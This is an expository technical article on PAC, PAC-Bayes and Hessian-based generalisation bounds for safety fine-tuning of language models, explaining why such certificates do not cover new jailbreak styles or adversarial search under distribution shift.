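# Generalisation guarantees for safety fine-tuning under distribution shift

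## What a generalisation guarantee says and what safety fine-tuning needs

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a pretrained language model to refuse harmful requests or to judge correctly whether a text is harmful. Before this training, the model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse anything. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and train the model to produce those refusals. In preference training, the model writes two or more answers to a request, people or another model pick the best one, and the developer adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. Many developers also train a safety judge, a separate model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The system around them uses the classification to block a reply, let it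 through or pass it to a person.

Safety fine-tuning uses a finite set of examples. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) fine-tunes safety judges on four public datasets, which range from 792 to 300,567 labelled examples. Users of a deployed model will send it requests that appear in no such dataset, and some will look for wording that defeats the training. A jailbreak style is a recognisable way of wording or framing a harmful request so that a safety-tuned model complies, such as presenting the request as fiction or translating it into a language with little safety data. Developers train on the styles they know of, but people then invent new ones. Researchers have measured how tuned models perform on styles left out of training, but those measurements cover only the styles they tried.

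A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that bounds a model's failure rate on inputs nobody has examined, based on its record on a sample. Such theorems apply to language models as to any other predictor. But a failure rate is always defined over some population of inputs, and the theorem determines which population the bound covers.

### Risk, sample and distribution

Let h be the tuned model and x a prompt, and let the loss ℓ(h, x) be 1 when the model fails on x and 0 when it does not. For a chat model, failing means complying with a harmful request; for a judge, it means giving the wrong label. Let D be a probability distribution over prompts. The risk of h is its average loss over D:

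R_D(h) = E[ℓ(h, x)], with x a random draw from D.

With a loss of 0 or 1 this is simply the probability that the model fails on a random prompt from D. The empirical risk is the average loss on a sample S of n prompts:

R̂_S(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, x₁) + … + ℓ(h, xₙ)].

Anyone who holds the sample can compute the empirical risk. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has D.

Independent sampling connects the two. Every prompt in S must come from D, and the choice of one prompt must not influence the choice of another. A model h chosen without looking at S then fails on each prompt independently with probability R_D(h), so the number of failures in n prompts follows a binomial distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in the theory and adds that every result depends on it. His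 example is rain forecasting, where consecutive days are not quite independent but well-separated days are close enough. Safety data have a similar problem, since fifty prompts made by swapping nouns in one template provide much less evidence than fifty independently sampled prompts.

The standard form of guarantee goes by the name PAC, for "probably approximately correct". As Guedj (2026), in *On generalisation and learning*, writes it (with slightly different symbols),

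P[ R_D(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + B(n, δ) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the risk on the distribution that supplied the sample is at most the empirical risk plus a gap B. The gap shrinks as the sample size n grows and widens as the confidence level 1 − δ rises. Guedj describes δ as the probability of being misled by the training set, so it is not the probability of failure on the next prompt. At δ = 0.05, if a laboratory repeated the procedure many times with a fresh sample each time, the bound would be false in at most about one run in twenty.

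In that formula, D is both the distribution that supplies the sample and the population over which the theorem limits the risk. In deployment, prompts come from some other distribution, D′, and any difference between D and D′ is a distribution shift. Some shifts only change proportions. For example, a style that makes up 5% of D might make up 60% of D′. Other shifts introduce prompts from outside the support of D (the set of inputs to which D gives positive probability), which no sample from D could contain, however large.

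A sample with no prompts in a given style can't show whether that style is absent from D or just rare. If 3,000 independent prompts from D include none in a style chosen beforehand, then with 95% confidence that style makes up at most 0.1% of D (the arithmetic is below). *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) covers the harder case of limiting the share of the most common category missing from the sample, which requires an allowance for the number of categories. Both limits apply to a style's share of D, not to its share of next month's traffic, which an attacker can influence.

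### Testing a model that no longer changes

The simplest guarantee comes from a held-out test. The developer freezes the model, draws n new prompts from D and counts the failures. Suppose there are none. If the true risk were ε, a clean run would have probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the largest risk that still leaves a clean run a 5% chance:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

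So 300 clean prompts certify, at 95% confidence, that the risk over D is at most 1%, and 3,000 certify that it is at most 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in this bound requires ten times as many prompts.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds from zero failures to papers of 1934 and 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of such a bound when some were reporting series of keyhole operations without complications. The highest complication rate that such a series still allows is about 3/n, where n is the number of operations and is above 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks. A model with no failures on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, may still have a failure rate as high as 0.57%. Kaur also finds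 that a model with a 0.1% failure rate gets through the benchmark without a failure 77% as often as a model with half that rate, so a result of zero failures is weak evidence for telling the two apart. Kaur works at a security vendor's research laboratory, but the calculation is easy to check.

Suppose a model receives harmful prompts in 20 known styles, each equally often, so D is an even mixture of 20 distributions, one for each style. The tuned model fails on 0.1% of prompts from D. After its release, a 21st style appears.

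Even without the 21st style, this model, which fails on 0.1% of prompts, has only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through a held-out test of 3,000 prompts without a failure. It will typically fail three times, and the exact binomial calculation then gives an upper limit of 0.26%. A model therefore needs a true failure rate well below 0.1% to regularly pass a test that certifies 0.1% by requiring no failures. Langford also gives a popular approximation, in which the gap between the observed failure rate and the upper limit is √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With three failures in 3,000, it gives a limit of 2.3%, about nine times the exact one. He recommends the exact calculation because, near zero error, the approximations are looser by far more than a constant factor.

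### Why a model fitted to the data pays more

The coin-toss argument requires the model to be fixed before the test prompts are drawn. Langford describes a learner who must commit to a classifier in front of a verifier before the examples arrive. In fine-tuning, the training prompts come first and the model is then fitted to them. In the extreme case, a model could refuse only the exact n prompts in its training set and comply with everything else. Its empirical risk would be zero, but its risk would be close to 100%.

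Milder selection also undermines the guarantee. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate models, each with a true risk of 0.2%, on 3,000 prompts. Each model has about a 0.25% chance of showing no failures. If the models fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one shows no failures is above 90%. If the developer picks that model and applies the 3/n rule, they will certify a risk of at most 0.1%, when the true risk is twice that.

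The fix is to divide δ among the candidates. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/1,000, the probability that any of the 1,000 bounds fails is at most δ. This follows from the union bound (the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances), and it holds whether or not the models' failures are independent. The clean candidate's limit becomes ln(1,000/0.05)/3,000, or 0.33%, and this bound is true.

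The division need not be even. Before seeing the data, the developer may assign each possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1, and give h the share δ·P(h) of the permitted error. This is the Occam's razor bound, and in the case of zero empirical risk it reads

R_D(h) ≤ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

The new term, ln(1/P(h)), penalises complexity. It is small if the developer gave the model h a high prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, and it grows as that weight shrinks. Langford calculates its effect for a forecaster who always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If the 100 days are held-out test data, the interval for the true error rate is 30% to 47%, with δ = 0.1 split equally between the two ends. If they are training data and the forecaster had a prior weight of 0.1, the interval widens to 26% to 51%.

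Dividing P(h) by ten barely loosens the bound, but fine-tuning selects one setting of billions of weights, so P(h) can be extremely small. With 3,000 clean prompts and equal weights on 2⁴³⁰⁰ possible models, the exact form of the bound already allows a failure rate of 63%, and 4,300 bits is a minute fraction of what it takes to write down a modern language model. A bound that allows a failure rate of 100% is vacuous, because no failure rate can be higher. PAC-Bayes, noise-stability and compression bounds measure complexity in different ways, and all aim to keep the complexity term small enough for the bound to be useful.

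A held-out test is easier than computing a guarantee from the training data, but it requires withholding examples from training, which Langford notes is a severe loss for some problems. Lamb and colleagues make the same point about labelled safety data, which are scarce. They add that a held-out bound depends only on the error count and the sample size, so it cannot show which features of a model go with good generalisation. They have computed certificates for safety judges from the judges' own training data. These certificates hold only while the prompts, the model being judged, its system prompt and its decoding settings stay the same. Lamb and colleagues class a change in any of these as distribution shift and leave it outside the scope of their work.

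### Three demands on a safety-tuned model

People who ask for a guarantee on safety fine-tuning may mean any of three things, and the theory so far covers one of them.

The weakest requirement is a low average failure rate on the known styles, that is, a small R_D(h). Held-out tests and complexity-based bounds can both establish this, given enough data. But a low average can hide a much higher failure rate on one style. In the 20-style example, an overall risk of 0.1% could mean no failures on 19 styles and a 2% failure rate on the other. If users shifted entirely to that style, the model's failure rate would rise twentyfold, even though no new style had appeared.

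A stronger requirement is a low failure rate on a 21st style that appears in neither the training nor the test data. That style has probability zero under D. Suppose two models behave identically on the first 20 styles, but on the 21st one refuses every harmful prompt and the other complies with all of them. They have the same risk over D and the same results on every possible sample from D, so a held-out test gives them the same certificate, and ten times more data from the 20 styles would not distinguish them. Kaur's list of what an evaluation must establish makes a similar distinction. It includes a sufficient sample, which is a matter of how many prompts are tested, and two requirements that are not, namely a test distribution that represents deployment and robustness that extends beyond the specific test items.

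The most demanding requirement is that no adversary should be able to find a failure. This concerns the worst input rather than the average, so ℓ(h, x) must be 0 for every x that the adversary can construct. A risk of 0.1% falls far short, since an attacker who draws prompts from D at random has an even chance of finding a failure within 693 attempts. A skilled attacker searches for failures instead of drawing at random. Kaur observes that a harm rate always depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, as well as on the model. A better search procedure therefore raises the rate even when the weights stay the same.

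Worst-case safety would imply the other two, at least for prompts within the adversary's reach, but neither of them implies worst-case safety. A low average on the known styles implies nothing about the 21st, and a low average on the 21st would still leave prompts for an attacker to find.

*Learning Theory*, a page in the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project, argues that average-case safety arguments give little assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. It suggests resistance to held-out jailbreaks as one benchmark for adversarial training, which would check empirically whether safety extends to new styles of jailbreak. It also asks for "a PAC-Bayes or compressive bound on remaining jailbreak probability", a question on which AISI knew of no prior work.

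AISI lists the question under worst-case robustness, but the question is about a probability, and the page doesn't say which distribution that probability is taken over. If the distribution is the one the training prompts came from, the question is about average risk on known prompt styles, and existing bounds provide much of the answer. If the distribution is meant to include whatever attackers try next, the developer has no sample from it.

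## PAC-Bayes bounds for a fine-tuned network

The Occam's razor bound penalises a model h by ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is its prior probability. Fine-tuning adjusts real-valued weights, and a prior spread smoothly over a continuum gives each exact setting of them probability zero, which makes the penalty infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by bounding the average risk over a distribution of models. The developer fixes one distribution over model weights before seeing the sample (the prior, P) and chooses another afterwards (the posterior, Q). The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the prior need not reflect anyone's beliefs. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, calls it an auxiliary construction for deriving the bound, and a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose rather than false.

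The penalty is now the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = E[ln(Q(h)/P(h))], with h a random draw from Q.

KL(Q‖P) is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on models to which P gave little probability. If there are only countably many models and Q puts all its probability on one model h, it equals ln(1/P(h)), which is the Occam penalty. Seldin compares bounds that depend on the richness of a whole model class to a buffet, where customers pay at the entrance however much they eat. PAC-Bayes is more like a restaurant where customers pay afterwards for the dishes they took.

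### The derivation

Write R_D(Q) for the average of R_D(h) over random models h from Q, and R̂_S(Q) for the same average of the empirical risk. The proof in Seldin's textbook begins with an inequality that involves no data at all. Let f be any function that assigns a number to each model. Then for every Q,

E_Q[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f(h)].

This is the change-of-measure inequality. To prove it, we write f(h) as the sum of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) and ln(e^f(h) · P(h)/Q(h)). The average of the first term under Q is the KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the average of the second term is at most ln E_Q[e^f(h) · P(h)/Q(h)], which equals ln E_P[e^f(h)]. Because the inequality holds for all Q at once, the developer may look at the sample before choosing Q.

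The next task is to pick a useful f. For two failure rates q and p, let

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the KL divergence between two biased coins. Set f(h) = n · kl(R̂_S(h)‖R_D(h)), a measure of how badly the sample misrepresents the risk of h. The right-hand side now contains Z = E_P[e^f(h)], a single random quantity that depends on the sample and not on Q. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, Z is at most E_S[Z]/δ, where E_S is the average over all samples that the developer might have drawn.

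E_S[Z] is an average over models, then over samples. Because the developer fixed P without looking at S, we can swap the two averages, so it is enough to bound E_S[e^{f(h)}] for a fixed model h that does not depend on S.

**This is where the shared distribution enters.** Let p = R_D(h). If the n prompts are independent draws from D, the binomial probability of k failures is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k),

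where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n. For the same k,

e^f(h) = (k/n)^k · (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / [p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)].

Multiply the two and p cancels. What remains, C(n, k) · (k/n)^k · (1 − k/n)^(n−k), is itself a binomial probability and so at most 1. There are n + 1 possible values of k, so the whole sum is at most n + 1, and a finer count brings it down to 2√n. Since kl is convex, the kl between two averages is at most the average kl, and the pieces combine into the final statement. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for every Q,

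kl(R̂_S(Q)‖R_D(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

The cancellation works only if the p that generated the failures is also the p inside kl. Suppose someone tries to prove the same bound for a deployment distribution D′ using a sample from D, and model h never fails on D but fails on half the prompts from D′. Every sample then shows zero failures, so kl(0‖½) equals ln 2 and e^f(h) equals 2ⁿ. With a moment that large, the rest of the proof gives a bound that permits a failure rate on D′ of one half or more. Computing the 2ⁿ also requires already knowing the failure rate on D′. The theorem therefore implies nothing about D′. Bounds that do cover D′ include another term for the size of the shift, which requires information from outside the sample.

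Seldin lists the assumption among the theory's pitfalls. He notes that the guarantees also don't apply when deploying the model changes its environment, as when a forecast of network congestion leads operators to reroute traffic. His example of an adversarial environment is spam filtering, where senders alter their messages to get past the filter, much as attackers reword harmful requests.

### The McAllester, Seeger and Catoni forms

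The final statement above is the Seeger form. It bounds R_D(Q) only implicitly, so a developer has to find numerically the largest risk p for which kl(R̂_S(Q)‖p) stays within the limit. The general inequality 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q‖p) turns it into the McAllester form, which anyone can read off directly:

R_D(Q) ≤ R̂_S(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n ).

Like the square-root approximation for held-out tests, the McAllester form is less accurate near zero error. If the sample contains no failures and the right-hand side of the Seeger form is c, the Seeger limit is 1 − e^(−c), or roughly c when c is small, while the McAllester limit is √(c/2). At c = 0.001, these limits are 0.1% and 2.2%.

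The Catoni form has a constant C > 0 that the developer sets before seeing the data:

R_D(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−C · R̂_S(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−C)).

It drops the factor 2√n, so with a lucky choice of C it slightly beats the Seeger form. A developer who would rather search for the best C afterwards can put the factor back, as Guedj does in one of his bounds for neural networks. There is also a simpler, linear version, which Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, analyse:

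R_D(Q) ≤ R̂_S(Q) + λ · [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] + 1/(8nλ),

with λ > 0 again set in advance. Its attraction is that the best Q has an explicit formula. It is the prior reweighted by exp(−R̂_S(h)/λ), so that models with fewer failures on the sample gain probability.

The Seeger form suits the published certificate because it is never looser than the McAllester form. Guedj notes that, for a bounded loss, no other way of comparing the two risks improves on it by more than a logarithmic term. However, the Seeger form is awkward as a training objective. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained with the square-root form, which still supplies a useful gradient when the bound is above 100%. The Catoni forms are also common in training because the developer can set the trade-off between empirical risk and KL divergence. Theorists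 like the linear Catoni form because they can solve it exactly.

### A prior centred on the pretrained weights

Let W₀ be the pretrained weights and W the fine-tuned ones, each written as one long list of d numbers. Take P to be a Gaussian distribution centred on W₀ with independent noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, and Q to be the same noise centred on W. The general formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians, which Dziugaite and Roy give, contains terms for the difference in their spreads. Here the spreads are equal, those terms cancel, and the number of weights d drops out:

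KL(Q‖P) = ‖W − W₀‖² / (2σ²).

With the prior centred on the pretrained weights, only the distance that fine-tuning moved the weights enters the KL term. If the prior were centred on zero, the numerator would be ‖W‖², so the bound would also have to account for everything the network learned in pretraining. For seven billion weights with a typical size of 0.02, the KL would be about 14 billion at σ = 0.01, far too large for any safety dataset to give a useful bound.

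Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, base their analysis of fine-tuning on this pair of distributions. They assume, as the derivation requires, that the training examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. They also constrain the distance during training. If a layer is outside a set radius of its pretrained weights after a training step, their algorithm moves it back within that radius.

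Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 1, and σ is 0.01. If spread evenly over seven billion weights, this distance is a change of about 0.000012 in each. The KL term is then 1/(2 × 0.0001) = 5,000. Suppose also that the noisy models make no errors on the sample and that δ = 0.05. The table gives the resulting upper limits on risk, along with the limit from a clean held-out test of the same size.

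| Examples | McAllester | Seeger | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 39% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 4.9% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 0.50% | 0.0003% |

With 10,000 examples the bound is not vacuous, but it is too weak to justify releasing a model. Certifying a failure rate of 0.1% from those examples with the Seeger form would require a KL term of at most about 1.7, which would limit the weights to moving a distance of less than 0.02. More noise also shrinks the KL term. At σ = 0.1, moving the same distance of 1 gives a KL term of only 50.

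The number of weights still affects the bound through R̂_S(Q), the failure rate of the network after noise is added to its weights. Independent noise of standard deviation σ on d weights has a total length of about σ√d. For seven billion weights and σ = 0.01, that is about 840, so the noise moves the network hundreds of times further than the fine-tuning did. If the noise ruins the network, a small KL term does not help. Fine-tuning only ten million of the weights and freezing the rest cuts the length of the noise to about 32, because frozen weights need no noise. How much noise a network tolerates depends on the curvature of its loss, which can also guide the choice of σ.

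The developer can try more than one value of σ. Dziugaite and Roy use an infinite list of candidate variances for the prior, give the j-th candidate the share 6/(π²j²) of δ, and pick the best afterwards. Choosing even the hundredth candidate adds less than 10 to the numerator of the bound.

### When pretraining has already seen the sample

The prior may depend on anything except the sample used to compute the bound. The derivation uses this condition when it swaps the two averages. The prior may therefore depend on D, on a different sample from D, or on trillions of words of web text.

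Much pretraining data comes from the web, where public safety datasets are also available, so the two can overlap. Suppose that the pretraining data included all 10,000 fine-tuning examples and that the pretrained model memorised the right responses. Fine-tuning then has almost nothing to change. The KL term and the empirical risk are both near zero, and the Seeger formula gives an upper limit of about 0.08%, yet the model might fail on most new prompts from D. The overlap invalidates the proof of the limit, though the limit may still hold in a given case, since a model can see examples without memorising them.

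A developer who did not do the pretraining may be unable to check whether the pretraining data included the fine-tuning sample. Prompts written after the pretraining data were complete avoid this problem, although D is then the distribution of those newer prompts. Another option is to split the sample, fit the centre of the prior to one part, and compute the bound on the other. Guedj reports results for networks built from on–off units on a dataset of internet advertisements. A prior centred on random initial weights gave a bound of 28.3%, and a prior trained on half the data gave 5.8%. The networks' test error rates were 3.8% and 3.3%, so nearly all the improvement was in the bound. Pretrained weights can serve the same purpose as a prior trained on half the data, as long as the pretraining data did not include the fine-tuning sample.

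### Noisy weights and the deployed model

R_D(Q) is the failure rate of a system that draws fresh weights from Q for every prompt, but laboratories deploy W itself. Q assigns probability zero to the exact weights W, so W could fail on every prompt without changing R_D(Q). Such a network would be odd, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. Dziugaite and Roy state that their results concern a network with random weights, and that they would like to better control the error of the network at the centre of the noise.

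Reducing the noise does not solve this. In the example, reducing σ to 0.001 raises the KL term from 5,000 to 500,000, and with no noise the term is infinite. *Tighter Generalisation Bounds via Interpolation* (Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a major drawback of bounds based on KL divergence, because in practice people train and use single networks. Bounds based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, can handle a single network, but most give no explicit rate at which the gap shrinks as the sample grows. Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that one such bound can never improve on what a plain test of the prior would give.

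A developer could instead deploy a single noisy model drawn at random from Q. If the average risk is at most 4.9%, the draw has at least a 50% chance of having a risk of at most 9.8%, which makes releasing it a defensible gamble. For a safety judge, the developer could also deploy a majority vote over the noisy models. The vote has at most twice their average risk, by a standard result in Seldin's textbook, but approximating it means running many copies of the judge on each prompt. The remaining option is to show that W and its noisy copies behave alike, which takes an argument about noise stability.

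### From vacuous bounds to Dziugaite and Roy

For a long time the bounds for neural networks were vacuous. The classical ones rest on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least the number of weights, so the bounds become informative only when there are more examples than weights. Dziugaite and Roy note that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, a network with 72 units in its first layer already has too many weights. In the late 1990s Peter Bartlett showed that the size of the weights can matter more than their number, and many theorists came to think that bounds of this type explained, at least qualitatively, why networks generalise. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated modern versions of these bounds on networks trained in the ordinary way and found that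 the bounds were vacuous too.

Dziugaite and Roy revived an idea from Langford and Caruana (2001), who took a network with two hidden units, measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose noticeably, and used those distances to set the noise in a PAC-Bayes posterior. This fails in a large network, where hardly any single weight affects the training error by itself. Dziugaite and Roy instead started from a trained network and used gradient descent on the bound itself to adjust the mean and noise level of every weight together. On a two-class version of MNIST, using networks with up to millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples, they obtained upper bounds on the error of between 16% and 22%, compared with about 3% error on a held-out test set. They call these bounds loose, but as far as they knew, nobody had computed a non-vacuous bound for a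 network of that kind before.

Later researchers brought the bounds for MNIST down to about 1.5%, mostly by splitting the data and training the prior on one part. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that these successes explain much. They prove that, for a broad class of PAC-Bayes bounds that includes the McAllester and Seeger forms and the linear Catoni form, the best bound any posterior can reach depends only on n, δ and the distribution of empirical risk across models drawn from the prior. If a good bound exists, the prior must already have given enough probability to models that do well on the sample, and the theorem doesn't explain why it did. For safety fine-tuning, the best bound therefore depends on how many noisy copies of the pretrained model already handle the sample well, and it would stay the same even if every one of those copies behaved differently on a 21st jailbreak style.

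Picard-Weibel and colleagues also calculate how much probability the prior must give to accurate models. To certify an error of 1.5% on MNIST's 60,000 examples with the linear Catoni form, at δ = 0.035, the prior must give a probability of more than about 5 × 10⁻¹² to models with a training error below 1.65%. A model that guesses each digit at random has a chance of less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of doing so well. The required probability depends heavily on the form of the bound. If the prior contains models with no training errors, the Seeger form certifies the same 1.5% when their total probability is only about 10⁻³⁹⁰. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that tighter bounds would require less prior probability, but their general point still holds because random guessing falls short of either threshold by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude.

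Picard-Weibel and colleagues' practical objection is harder to answer. When a developer trains the prior on part of the data and gives it little noise, the posterior has to stay close to the prior, and the rest of the data in effect serves as a test set. They compared fourteen published certificates of this kind with ordinary test bounds, and the test bound was tighter in thirteen cases. They treat 2022 work by Lotfi and colleagues differently, because its prior did not depend on the training data and favoured networks that compress well. Those bounds were still tight, which Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute to compression rather than to PAC-Bayes.

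## Noise-stability and Hessian bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound is useful for the deployed weights W only if copies of W with random noise added still have low loss, and W's loss is close to theirs. Both depend on noise stability, which is how little the network's loss changes when such noise is added.

### Why trained networks absorb noise

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) trained VGG-19, a deep image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer at a time, at 10% of the input's norm. The noise's relative effect shrank rapidly as the signal passed through the higher layers.

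A single layer shows why. The layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A. Random noise points in every direction, so A stretches it by an average amount, but training can line up A's strongest directions with the inputs that matter. Arora and colleagues define noise sensitivity as the expected squared size of the noise's effect, relative to the squared size of the layer's output. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation ‖x‖ on each coordinate, it equals

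‖A‖_F² · ‖x‖² / ‖Ax‖²,

where ‖A‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of A. A 100-by-100 matrix that only rotates its input has a sensitivity of 100. A matrix with the same sum of squares that puts all its stretching into the direction of x has a sensitivity of 1.

The "layer cushion" is one over the square root of this sensitivity, taken at the worst training example. Training increased the cushion, most of all in the higher layers. Arora and colleagues also trained two copies of a smaller network, one on real labels and one on randomly shuffled labels. Both reached 100% accuracy on their training data. The network trained on real labels had larger cushions and scored 77.22% on validation data, compared with 9.86% for the other network.

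Arora and colleagues' theorem shows that a network with large cushions has a small effective number of parameters, which gives a generalisation bound. On VGG-19, the closest earlier bound of this type was about 10¹⁵. Theirs was orders of magnitude smaller, though still far above the observed error. The bound applies to a compressed version of the network, not the original. They could extend it to the original if they showed that the cushions hold over the whole domain as well as on the training set, but they leave this to future work. Prompts in a new jailbreak style might produce vectors that a layer barely amplifies. Cushions measured on old prompts could not then be used to predict how noise affects the new ones.

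### Averaging the loss over noise

The Hessian form replaces these layer-by-layer measurements with the curvature of the loss. Let f(W) be the average loss on the sample, and let U be noise with an independent Gaussian entry of standard deviation σ for every weight. For small noise, Taylor's expansion gives

f(W + U) ≈ f(W) + U·∇f(W) + ½ · UᵀHU,

where ∇f is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. Now average over the noise. The entries of U have mean zero, so the gradient term vanishes. The product of two different entries also averages to zero, while the square of an entry averages to σ². Only the diagonal of H survives:

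E[f(W + U)] ≈ f(W) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H).

The Hessian trace Tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The error in this approximation is of order σ³.

The same expansion applies to the risk over D. If the average curvature over D is not negative, the noisy copies have a risk at least as high as that of W, up to terms of order σ³. A bound on their risk then also bounds the risk of the deployed weights, which the plain PAC-Bayes theorem could not do.

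It remains to choose σ. Let r be the distance from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones, so that the KL divergence is r²/(2σ²). Leaving out constants and the confidence term, a linear PAC-Bayes bound limits the gap between risk and empirical risk to

(σ²/2) · Tr(H) + r²/(2σ²n).

More noise raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at σ² = r/√(n · Tr(H)), and it then comes to

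r · √(Tr(H)/n).

With a distance of 1, a trace of 100 and 10,000 examples, the best σ² is 0.001. The curvature and KL terms each contribute 0.05, so the gap is 0.1. At σ = 0.01, the value in the earlier PAC-Bayes example, the curvature term would be 0.005 but the KL term would be 0.5, so that example used too little noise for a network this flat.

These gaps are measured in a smooth loss, because a loss that is always 0 or 1 has no useful derivatives. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. When a judge with two labels makes an error, its cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.69, so its failure rate is at most its average loss divided by 0.69. A gap of 0.1 therefore allows a failure rate of up to 14%, even with zero training loss.

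### The two fine-tuning theorems

Ju and colleagues, whose choice of prior and distance limit came up earlier, prove a version that counts curvature only in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. Let vᵢ be the change in the weights of layer i, and let Hᵢ⁺ be that layer's Hessian with any negative curvature removed. Then with probability at least 0.99, and for any fixed ε close to zero,

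L(W) ≤ (1 + ε) · L̂(W) + (1 + ε) · √(C/n) · Σᵢ √hᵢ + O(n^(−3/4)),

where L is the risk, L̂ the empirical risk, and hᵢ the largest value of vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ over all the examples that D can produce. The theorem requires a feed-forward network, a loss of at most C, and activation functions and a loss that are twice differentiable, with first and second derivatives that do not change too abruptly. If the developer keeps layer i within a distance αᵢ of its pretrained weights, hᵢ is at most αᵢ² times the largest trace, which brings back the product of distance and √(trace/n).

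Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, prove a bound for all weights within a distance r of the pretrained ones at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(W) ≤ (1 + ε) · L̂(W) + (1 + ε) · √(Cαr²/n) + O(n^(−3/4) · ln(1/δ)).

Here α is an upper limit on the Hessian trace for every W in that region and every example D can produce. The loss must again lie between 0 and C and be twice differentiable, and its Hessian must change smoothly with the weights. Plain cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a developer would have to cap it smoothly.

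Nobody can compute α or hᵢ from a sample, because each is a maximum over examples that the sample may not contain. Ju and colleagues suggest taking D to be the union of the training, validation and test sets. That makes hᵢ measurable, but the result describes only those examples and does not certify anything about unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues call their bound non-vacuous because, with measured traces, it matches the scale of the gaps they observe. This is good evidence that curvature relates to generalisation, but a certificate would need a proven limit on α.

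The remainder terms are a problem at the scale of language models. In the proof sketch by Zhang and colleagues, one of them is of order σ²√(p/n), where p is the number of weights, so the bound depends on p even though the KL divergence does not. With seven billion weights and the worked case's σ² of 0.001, this term is 0.84 before any constants, about eight times the main term.

Both theorems also rely twice on the assumption that training and test prompts come from the same distribution D, first in the PAC-Bayes inequality and again in the step from average curvature on the sample to average curvature over D. A proof for test prompts from a shifted distribution D′ would have to replace both steps.

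### Training for noise stability

Zhang and colleagues use the derivation to design a training method. Each update of noise stability optimisation has four steps:

1. Draw a random noise vector U.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at W + U and at W − U.
3. Average the two gradients, and repeat with further noise vectors if the computing budget allows.
4. Move W against the average gradient.

Using opposite signs cancels the term U·∇f(W) exactly within each pair, instead of only on average over many draws, and leaves the loss plus the curvature penalty. Each step takes twice as much computation as a step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method.

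When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier to grade retinal disease, one-sided noise raised test accuracy only slightly, from 61.7% with SGD to 62.3%, while two-sided noise raised it to 66.6%. The curvature formula predicted the measured effect of noise on the loss to within 3%. Across six image datasets, their method reduced the Hessian trace by 15.8% on average and improved test accuracy by up to 2.4 points compared with other methods that seek flat minima. The flattest model was not always the most accurate. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, SGD scored 80.0% with a trace of 3,674, while their method scored 78.1% with a trace of 2,958.

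These traces are large enough to make the guarantee loose. On a dataset of indoor scenes with 4,824 training images, the method's trace of 2,737 would give a gap of about 0.75 at a distance of 1.

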